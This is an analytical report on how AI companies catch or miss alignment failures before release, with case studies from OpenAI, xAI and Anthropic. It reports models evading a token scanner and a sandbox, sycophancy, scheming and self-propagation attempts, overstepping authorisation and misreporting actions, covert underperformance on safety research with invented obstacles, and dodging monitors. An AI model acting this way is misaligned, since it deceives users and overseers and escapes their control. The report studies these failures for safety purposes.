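# Organisational practices that predict whether an AI company catches alignment failures before release

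## What it takes to catch an alignment failure before release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model fell short of the company's safety standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Which practices make an AI company more likely to catch a failure like this before release? And could an outsider examine those practices and predict which company will miss its next failure?

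Better testing alone doesn't stop a company from releasing a misaligned model. Someone has to write up the test results and pass them to a person who can hold back the launch. That person then has to hold it back, perhaps with customers waiting and a competitor about to release its own model. A company can therefore know that a model deceives its users and still release it.

### The basic terms

AI developers use the word alignment for the match between what a model does and what its developer intends. An alignment failure is behaviour that the developer did not intend and would not accept, such as deceiving users, flattering them, cheating on tasks or exceeding instructions. A model that gets a date wrong because it never learned the date has made an ordinary error, not an alignment failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, while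 solving a problem, tried to fetch other systems' private solutions from the evaluation backend. A scanner blocked the attempt because it recognised an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them at run time, so that the scanner never received the whole string. It also stated openly that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

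Release means making a model available to customers or the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, often before release, for example when engineers have it write code or run experiments. A catch is a failure that the company finds and acts on before release, and an escape is a failure that reaches users.

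A model can affect people outside the company before it is released. In another case that OpenAI described, a model under internal evaluation, which no customer could use, was working on a public contest in training small language models. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest rules asked for an upload to the public code site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and made the upload. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but several other contestants had already seen the method and later used it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can cause harm even if it never enters an outside product. They want auditors to examine internal deployment and a company's safety decisions as well as its products.

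Safety culture is the shared values and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other goals. It shows in whether an engineer who raises a problem just before a launch expects to be thanked or left out of the next meeting. Nobody can observe a culture directly, so researchers often survey staff. Safety climate is what staff say in these surveys, at one point in time, about the priority their organisation gives to safety. One measure is the share of staff who agree that their manager would delay a launch over a safety concern.

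That share is an indicator, an observable measure that helps to estimate something we can't observe directly. A leading indicator is available before the outcome, such as the proportion of internal safety reports answered within a week in the months before a launch. A lagging indicator comes after the outcome, such as the number of deceptive answers that users report in the three months after a release. The same event can be both. If a company finds a problem during internal use of a model and pauses that use, the pause is lagging evidence about the tests that missed the problem and leading evidence about the eventual release.

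### From training to launch

Companies arrange the path to release differently. The example here is OpenAI's path, which the company described in several documents during 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the path into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

During training, which is part of the research stage, a model typically learns from a large body of text and then goes through reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks, and a grading process rewards the attempts that score well. Cheating can start here, because a grading process that doesn't distinguish cheating from a real solution rewards both. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, automatically halts a job if monitoring detects that the model has got online, and can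 stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power.

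The next check comes before internal deployment. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which the model must pass before staff can use it (*Safety overview*, 2026). Once staff have a model, automated systems monitor its behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers: probes that read the model's internal activations, a second model that reviews its behaviour, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response.

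Monitored use can turn up failures that tests miss. The model that made the GitHub upload came from work on very long tasks, and OpenAI found that its existing evaluations had not captured the unwanted behaviour. It paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged every miss to be low severity. This is encouraging, but the replay tested the safeguards on the same kinds of failure they were based on, so it is weak evidence about how they would handle new kinds.

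OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three approaches: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, or stress-testing the model to bring out failures. The company also simulates deployment. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. A comparison with the previous model doesn't establish how many flags are too many, so somebody has to set that limit.

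A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for, what results require action, and who decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The evaluation group METR compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a deployment, and nine specified when or how often to run evaluations.

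Most of these policies centre on dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. In METR's comparison, OpenAI's policy covered biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's listed misalignment as a separate risk, and Naver's and xAI's listed loss of control. Under some policies, a model could therefore lie to customers about whether it finished their work without triggering any formal rule. Whether the company releases the model then depends on who hears about the lying and what they choose to do.

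### The four-step chain

Every catch takes four steps. A person or a monitor detects the failure. Someone reports it. Someone escalates the report to a person with power to act. That person stops the release or orders a fix. Since each step can only follow the one before it, the chance of a catch is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(catch) = P(detect) × P(report, given detected) × P(escalate, given reported) × P(stop or fix, given escalated)

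Suppose, for illustration, that the four values are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Their product is about 0.30, so a company with these values would miss about seven in ten failures before release, even though none of the four looks alarming alone.

In an example with 100 alignment failures, testing and monitoring miss 20, and staff don't report 8 of the 80 that are detected. About 22 of the 72 reports never reach anyone with the authority to stop the release, and in about 20 more cases someone with that authority lets it go ahead. In total, about 70 failures make it into the release, and somebody at the company already knew about roughly 50 of them.

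Perfect detection would therefore raise the chance of a catch only from 0.30 to 0.38. Raising the last step's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9 would bring the chance of a catch to 0.45. The table shows the chance of a catch if one step becomes certain while the others stay the same.

| Step | Assumed probability | Chance of a catch if this step becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 0.8 | 0.38 |
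| Report | 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Escalate | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| Stop or fix | 0.6 | 0.50 |

Making a step certain to succeed divides the overall chance of catching a failure by that step's previous probability, so perfecting the least reliable step raises the overall chance most. The ranking of steps depends on the numbers assumed. If tests found only 3 in 10 failures, for example, the overall chance would be 0.11, and perfect detection would more than triple it.

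The formula is exact, but changing one number while holding the others fixed is only approximate, because the steps affect each other. Sharper tests may find subtler failures, which managers find easier to dismiss. Staff who see that reports lead to no action may stop writing them, so a weak last step can weaken the second as well. Automation can also merge steps. When OpenAI's training system halts a job because the model has reached the internet, detection and action happen together, and nobody has to persuade a manager.

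The chain also leaves out false alarms. A company could catch every failure by releasing nothing, and people will stop paying attention to a monitor that interrupts them constantly. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less. Any measure of how much a company catches needs to be paired with a measure of how often it stops work unnecessarily.

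### Why a second route adds less than it seems to

A company can set up more than one route for catching a failure. Alongside its internal red team, the people assigned to provoke a system's failures, it might give an outside evaluator a separate line to the board. If each route has a 0.30 chance of catching a failure and the two are fully independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance that at least one catches it is 0.51. This is higher than the chance for a single route with perfect detection, because the other steps in that route can still fail.

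Real routes are rarely independent, because they tend to rely on the same people and tools. Two routes might be separate up to the point of escalation but end at the same executive, who makes one decision however many reports arrive. Each route gets a failure to that executive with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504, and at least one does so with probability 0.75. Multiplying by the executive's 0.6 gives 0.45, compared with 0.51 if the routes were fully independent. Adding more routes could not raise the figure above 0.6.

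Detection routes can also share a weakness. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working text before its answer. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than its predecessor at controlling that text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These were mostly adversarial set-ups, and in OpenAI's ordinary alignment tests the model broke fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor. Still, a model with this ability could defeat every route that depends on reading its reasoning. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could likewise defeat two teams' tests if they look artificial in the same way. In the extreme case, both routes miss exactly the same failures, and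 the second adds nothing to the original 0.30.

Deadline pressure also weakens several checks at once, because it affects the people who carry them out. A fixed launch date shortens the red team's testing, the outside evaluator's access and the executive's time to think.

### What "predict" demands of an indicator

An indicator can predict catches and escapes only if it is available before the outcome. A system card, the report on testing and known failures that a developer publishes with a model, usually comes out on the day of release. That is too late to predict whether that release contains an escape, though the card might help predict whether the next release will.

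The indicator also has to vary between companies. All twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contained some provision for accountability, so having one cannot distinguish a careful company from a careless one. Only nine of the twelve included conditions for halting deployment, so companies do differ on that measure, at least in their written policies.

Last, better scores on the indicator have to go with catching a larger share of failures. Raw counts are misleading. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months, together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Six reports could mean that the models misbehaved often, that the monitors worked well, or that the company was unusually candid. A rival with no reports might have better models or might not be looking for failures.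 Calculating the share requires a count of escapes, and some escapes go unnoticed for a long time.

An indicator can meet all three demands without causing companies to catch more failures. Suppose that having more safety staff leads companies both to answer safety reports faster and to catch more failures. Reply times would then be a sound basis for a forecast, but requiring every company to reply within a week would probably change very little.

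## Failures AI companies caught and failures they missed

Five alignment failures from 2025 and 2026 have a public record detailed enough to trace them through the four-step chain. The companies caught two and missed three. Three of the five happened at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and one at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. For most of them, the main source is the company itself, which had an interest in how the failure was portrayed.

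### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to the company's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. When one user jokingly pitched a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

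During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses with several reward signals, and the balance between them shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward agreement. The new signal and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

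The update then went through the usual checks. Automated evaluations scored it on maths, coding, chat and personality, and experienced staff talked with it at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI then ran safety evaluations and finally an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions. The automated results were good and the users in the A/B test liked the model, but none of the checks measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it used those results more to track progress than to block launches. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries pointed out.

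The human testers noticed something wrong, though accounts differ on how much. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was slightly off and worried about its tone, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate the user and to keep the conversation going. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If OpenAI's account is right, detection was only partial, because the testers sensed a problem without identifying it. Staff had already identified the sycophancy if the newspaper's account is right, and the process failed almost entirely at the last step, which was acting on that finding.

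In both accounts, the doubts reached the people deciding whether to launch. OpenAI said it had to choose whether to withhold an update with good metrics because of subjective impressions alone. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call". The post-mortem does not name the decision-maker. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update.

According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. These results outweighed the testers' judgement, but if people enjoy flattery, a test of what they enjoy will favour a more flattering model. User approval had also helped to produce the fault in training, so the results were not fully independent evidence that the model had no fault.

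OpenAI monitored the update for two days and decided by Sunday 27 April to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that this version, from late March, was sycophantic too, but the company did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders had already received odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman had asked colleagues to look into it. Sycophantic behaviour therefore seems to have reached users at least a month before the update that drew wide attention to it.

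The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. These cases can't be attributed to the April update, which was live for only a few days.

Afterwards OpenAI committed to treating deception, hallucination, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. But in October 2025, Turley told all staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

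### Grok and the retired instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok answers posts in public on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it produced antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

xAI published its explanation late that Friday. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it said, an update had changed code upstream of the bot, in a passage quoted by The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts*. The change unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI had retired. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. With the old instructions in place, Grok became susceptible to the content of existing X posts, including extremist ones. xAI stressed that the underlying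 language model was not the cause.

The faulty code ran for 16 hours, which puts its removal at around 3 p.m. Pacific time on 8 July. xAI froze Grok's X account that evening, though people could still talk to the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The company then deleted the code and restructured the system around it. It did not say who had approved the update.

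There is no sign that anyone at xAI knew of the problem before the update went live, so the failure was one of detection. The behaviour showed up within hours of ordinary use, so running a few hundred typical posts through the complete system, including its instructions, would probably have exposed it. Testing the language model alone would have found nothing, since by xAI's account the model was not at fault. A company that runs its full checks only on new models will miss failures of this sort. OpenAI had learned something similar from its April update to GPT-4o. It had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, and it later concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

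Some caution about xAI's explanation is warranted because only xAI could inspect the code, and outsiders had only its word about what it had intended. xAI said that the return of the retired instructions was unintended, but someone had originally written them on purpose, so it is unclear how much of the resulting tone the company had once wanted.

### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card that included an outside evaluator's advice not to deploy an earlier version of the model. The evaluator, Apollo Research, tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that conflict with the developer's. It had examined a snapshot saved partway through training.

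Apollo placed the snapshot in situations where deception would help it reach a goal. The snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it inside or outside the company. According to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), the snapshot tried to write self-spreading computer worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. The attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

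Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own tests of the snapshot, so it could have learned of the problem without Apollo. It attributed much of the problem to excessive obedience. The snapshot followed system prompts even when the instructions were harmful, and many of Apollo's tests used prompts with instructions to pursue a goal at all costs. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally left out some training data meant to counter this tendency. It added the data, continued training and released a later version.

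All four steps worked, and Anthropic made the decision, which was comparatively easy. Companies don't release half-trained snapshots, so Anthropic could follow Apollo's advice by continuing to train the model, as it would have done anyway. A finding of the same severity a week before launch would have been a harder test of the last step.

The fix got less outside scrutiny than the original problem. Anthropic did not formally repeat Apollo's assessment on the finished model. It relied on its own tests, including scenarios that had brought out the bad behaviour in the snapshot, and concluded that Apollo's findings largely no longer applied. That conclusion may well have been correct, but the system card gave readers only Anthropic's own evidence for it.

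### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra came much closer to reaching users. OpenAI had designed it to handle more complex tasks without human help and planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026, according to *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. On 28 September the Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

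Internal alignment tests had detected the problem. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether a model keeps to what the user has authorised. Astra would press on without asking permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even where this was risky. The other tested how honestly a model reports its own actions, and Astra sometimes gave a false account of what it had and hadn't done.

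Overstepping and misreporting make each other worse. A user can often undo the damage when a model oversteps and says so, but may never learn there is anything to undo if the model misreports what it did.

After agents it was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face earlier in the year, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. If this was one of the evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a single violation would have been enough to make it worse than its predecessor.

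GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on one test, but it did not always stay in bounds. On the day of the cancellation, the UK government's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model invented identities to deceive developers and planted malicious code in open-source projects. The model often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Even so, a company that only checks whether a new model is worse than its predecessor can miss faults that the two share.

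Jain publicly explained the decision, but it is less clear who made it. Jackson and 杨 both attribute it to OpenAI, without naming an executive or a committee. Jackson calls it seemingly unilateral, in that no government required it, and argues that a private company shouldn't make such a decision.

OpenAI cancelled the release the day before its developer conference, where it usually presents new products, and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also considers the suspicion that the cancellation was a publicity exercise, and answers that OpenAI would have known investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The cancellation may have hurt OpenAI less than the timing suggests, because the company gave up only an improvement to a product line that was already on sale. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the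 week before, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that something at OpenAI had changed since the GPT-4o update. In April 2025 the company used its deception tests mainly to track progress. In September 2026 poor results on such a test helped to stop a launch, as OpenAI had promised they could. But this decision was easier than the one OpenAI got wrong in 2025, because GPT-6.1 Astra had bad scores, whereas the GPT-4o update had good scores but its testers were uneasy. The cancellation is therefore little evidence that OpenAI would now stop a launch because of testers' unease alone.

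OpenAI said it would keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while working on the failings. A base model is the network after its initial training, before further training shapes its behaviour. OpenAI continued with the rest of the 6.1 series after the cancellation. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

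OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described it as a stronger model that needed less output to finish demanding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which the alignment chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card does not have. The name suggests a test of whether the model is honest about what is stopping it from finishing a task, which is close to one of the two faults that led to GPT-6.1's cancellation.

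If GPT-6.2 Astra uses the cancelled model's base, the repair must be in the later training and the safeguards. Such a repair is hard to judge from outside, because a developer who trains a model until it passes the tests it failed may have removed the fault or only taught the model to pass those tests. Scores for both models on an evaluation not used in the repair would help show which happened.

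### GPT-6 Astra's quiet underperformance

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor in that comparison, on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview credited improvements ranging from the initial training data to the grading of reinforcement learning tasks. On 4 November, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reported that the model did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

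Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then compared the model's performance on matched coding tasks framed as either safety research or capabilities research, which makes models more powerful. The model completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing, more than a third less than the roughly 16% it completed under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

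The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some safety research looks dubious out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitors so that researchers can improve them. OpenAI said that for many such tasks an open refusal would arguably have been right. The concealment made this an alignment failure, because a researcher who gets poor work without warning may conclude that the idea itself was bad, when after a refusal they could have rephrased the task or done it by hand.

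OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which would be hard to spot from results alone. The model failed about 90% of items under the safety framing and 84% under the other, so a single failure was only 0.90 / 0.84 ≈ 1.07 times as likely under the safety framing and is almost no evidence of whether the model was trying. The gap appears only when someone compares many tasks that differ in their framing and little else, which a monitor reviewing one session at a time doesn't do. Such a monitor could still notice an invented obstacle, but only by checking whether the obstacle was real.

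OpenAI tested the model extensively before release. According to the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the alignment chapter covers obedience to restrictions, deception in coding, behaviour with a broken search tool, conduct in realistic work environments and unintended communication between agents, and it includes outside evaluations by the AI Security Institute and Apollo. No heading in that chapter refers to the quality of the model's work on safety research. Before release, OpenAI already knew that the model could underperform undetected when testers instructed it to, but the November report described underperformance that nobody had asked for.

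There were other warnings at launch. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was "deeply worried" that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was becoming less useful for monitoring, according to the news site Transformer. Apollo found that the model mentioned being under evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had, so it could not be sure whether good behaviour in the tests meant anything. By contrast, Apollo had been able to give Anthropic blunt advice about Claude Opus 4 sixteen months earlier.

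The failure before release was in detection if staff first noticed the pattern after 3 September, and in reporting or escalation if some of them had noticed it during internal use. OpenAI found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning but did not find the exact cause, so it had no specific fault in training to correct. The tendency could also make later failures harder to detect, because companies increasingly use models for safety research, including work on monitors, and a model might do this work badly without saying so.

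### The cases against the four steps

The table covers only what happened before each model or update reached users.

| Case | Detected | Reported | Escalated | Stopped or fixed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Partly: testers were uneasy, but no test measured sycophancy | Yes | Yes | No: good metrics carried the launch | Escape |
| Grok update, July 2025 | No sign of it | – | – | – | Escape; code removed after 16 hours |
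| Claude Opus 4 snapshot, May 2025 | Yes: Apollo and Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes: further training | Catch |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes: internal alignment tests | Yes | Yes | Yes: release cancelled | Catch |
| GPT-6 Astra's underperformance, September 2026 | Unclear: monitors mostly missed it, and staff noticed at an unknown date | Unclear | Unclear | No | Escape; OpenAI published it in November |

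In both cases where companies caught the failure, formal tests produced a clearly bad result. In the GPT-4o case, the warning was only an impression, and OpenAI gave more weight to good metrics. This is consistent with companies acting more readily on measured failures than on suspected ones, but five cases are too few to establish it.

No case in the table clearly shows reporting or escalation failing, but that doesn't mean those steps rarely fail. When an engineer sees an alignment failure and doesn't report it, or a manager doesn't pass the report on, the company has no investigation to publish and may not know about the problem. These cases become public mainly when an employee discloses them or a court obtains internal messages.

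### Why these cases came to light

The five cases are not a random sample of alignment failures, because companies choose which catches to describe and a catch leaves few traces outside the company. If OpenAI had delayed an unannounced model by three weeks to fix a deception problem, no customer would have noticed. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch within weeks, became public after a newspaper reported it. Anthropic, by contrast, chose to publish Apollo's advice, and did so when it could add that it had largely dealt with the problem.

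Among the failures companies missed before release, Grok's praise of Hitler and ChatGPT's flattery surfaced within days because anyone could recognise them at a glance. But customers of GPT-6 Astra had no practical way to discover that the model tried less hard at one kind of research than another. The public knows because OpenAI looked and published what it found. Even developers don't see some failures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents had worked together for months through a messaging board that its employees didn't know about. Every list of missed failures leaves out those that nobody has noticed. Companies can also disclose failures late. Jackson wrote that OpenAI seemingly told officials nothing for weeks after its agents accessed Australian government medical data.

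A little algebra shows how far this can distort the picture. Let P be the true share of failures that a company catches, c the fraction of its catches that become public, and e the fraction of its escapes that do. The share of catches among the public cases is then

cP / (cP + e(1 − P))

This equals P only if c and e are equal, or if P is 0 or 1. Take the company from the earlier example, which catches 30 failures in 100 and misses 70. If it publishes 10 of its catches and outsiders learn of 7 escapes, the public record shows 10 catches in 17 cases, or 59%. If it publishes only 3 catches and outsiders learn of 35 escapes, the record shows 8%. Its actual catch rate is 30% either way. For the same reason, the two catches in the five cases here can't be used to estimate how often AI companies catch failures before release.

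The amount of detail a company gives can also change which step appears to have failed. OpenAI published a short post-mortem on GPT-4o, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a few days before its longer one of 2 May. In the short one, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term user feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. Someone filling in the table from that document alone would have recorded a failure of detection. In the longer one, OpenAI shifted much of the blame to the launch decision. Other companies that gave only one short explanation, such as xAI, might also appear to have failed at a different step if they had published a second.

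Hindsight also distorts the evidence. After the GPT-4o update went wrong, people looked back and found that testers had felt uneasy about it, but nobody does this for a launch that goes well. The update was one of five major updates to the model in about a year, and we can't tell whether testers' unease predicts failure without knowing how often they felt uneasy about the other four. If they said that something felt off before every launch, their warning in April carried little information, and OpenAI's decision to overrule it looks more reasonable than it does from the post-mortem.

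## What safety research in hazardous industries can predict

Safety researchers in other industries also face hindsight bias when they work backwards from an accident. Some avoid it by watching dangerous organisations during ordinary operation. Others survey staff at many sites and compare the answers with each site's accidents. The fieldwork has produced a list of promising practices, and the surveys show roughly how much an outsider could predict from a culture score.

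### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations in which a serious mistake could be disastrous. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, a summary of a 1991 paper by La Porte and Paula Consolini, lists three: the US air traffic control system, the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and the electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Researchers came to call these high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than expected given their exposure to risk.

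Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts wrote in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that, of everything their group studied, flight operations at sea came closest to the "edge of the envelope". The work is so complex that nobody on or off the ship can know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. The researchers were surprised to find daily work flexible, because they had expected the crew to follow procedures strictly, given an aircraft carrier's steep hierarchy and strong means of enforcing orders. Even the most junior sailor on deck can stop flight operations without asking an officer first if they see a danger.

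Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed findings like these into five principles. According to Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, their 1999 paper with David Obstfeld shifted attention from formal structure to what people in these organisations do from moment to moment. The table pairs each principle with a practice that researchers observed and a possible counterpart at an AI company.

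| Principle | Observed practice | Possible counterpart at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Carrier officers grade every landing, including the safe ones | Reviewing odd behaviour in models that passed their tests |
| Reluctance to simplify | Staff at Diablo Canyon kept rival analyses of a problem in play | Having two teams explain the same flagged behaviour separately |
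| Sensitivity to operations | Certain people on a carrier keep the whole picture of current operations in their heads | Knowing what every internal agent is doing at the moment |
| Commitment to resilience | Air traffic controllers gather behind a colleague whose screen is filling up and help to watch it | Rehearsing the withdrawal of a model |
| Deference to expertise | A junior sailor who sees a danger can stop flights | Letting the tester who understands a failure best pause a launch |

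OpenAI's agents used a messaging board for months without the staff knowing. Sensitivity to operations should close this kind of gap in awareness.

High reliability can also disappear quickly. In 2001 the US submarine Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing vessel while surfacing, and nine people died. The sonar operator and another technician had a duty to question their commanding officer's actions, but neither did. An article in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2003) describes the crew going from high to low reliability within hours. A culture survey a month earlier would probably have shown no sign of this change.

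### The argument that accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each event quickly triggers the next and leaves little time to recover. Extra safety devices can even make an accident more likely, because they add parts that can interact.

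Perrow also argued that complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and he doubted that one organisation could provide both. The carriers offer a partial answer, since their officers kept formal command while the people closest to a problem dealt with it.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons. No weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, but Sagan found a series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin sent pilots running to nuclear-armed interceptors, and an officer had to stop the aircraft on the runway. Sagan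 concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better, and that the military had often explained its near misses away instead of learning from them.

The two accounts conflict less than this suggests. Rochlin and colleagues accepted that the idea of normal accidents was well grounded in both experience and theory, but wanted to know why some organisations did so much better than it implied. An organisation that cuts its yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance over 30 years from 26% to 3%, which is a large improvement but doesn't rule a catastrophe out.

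Sagan's findings also give reason to be cautious about clean records. An AI company with a 14% chance of serious failure at each release would still have about a 5% chance of making 20 releases without one (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a clean record of that length can't confidently rule out a failure rate that high.

### Sites chosen for their success

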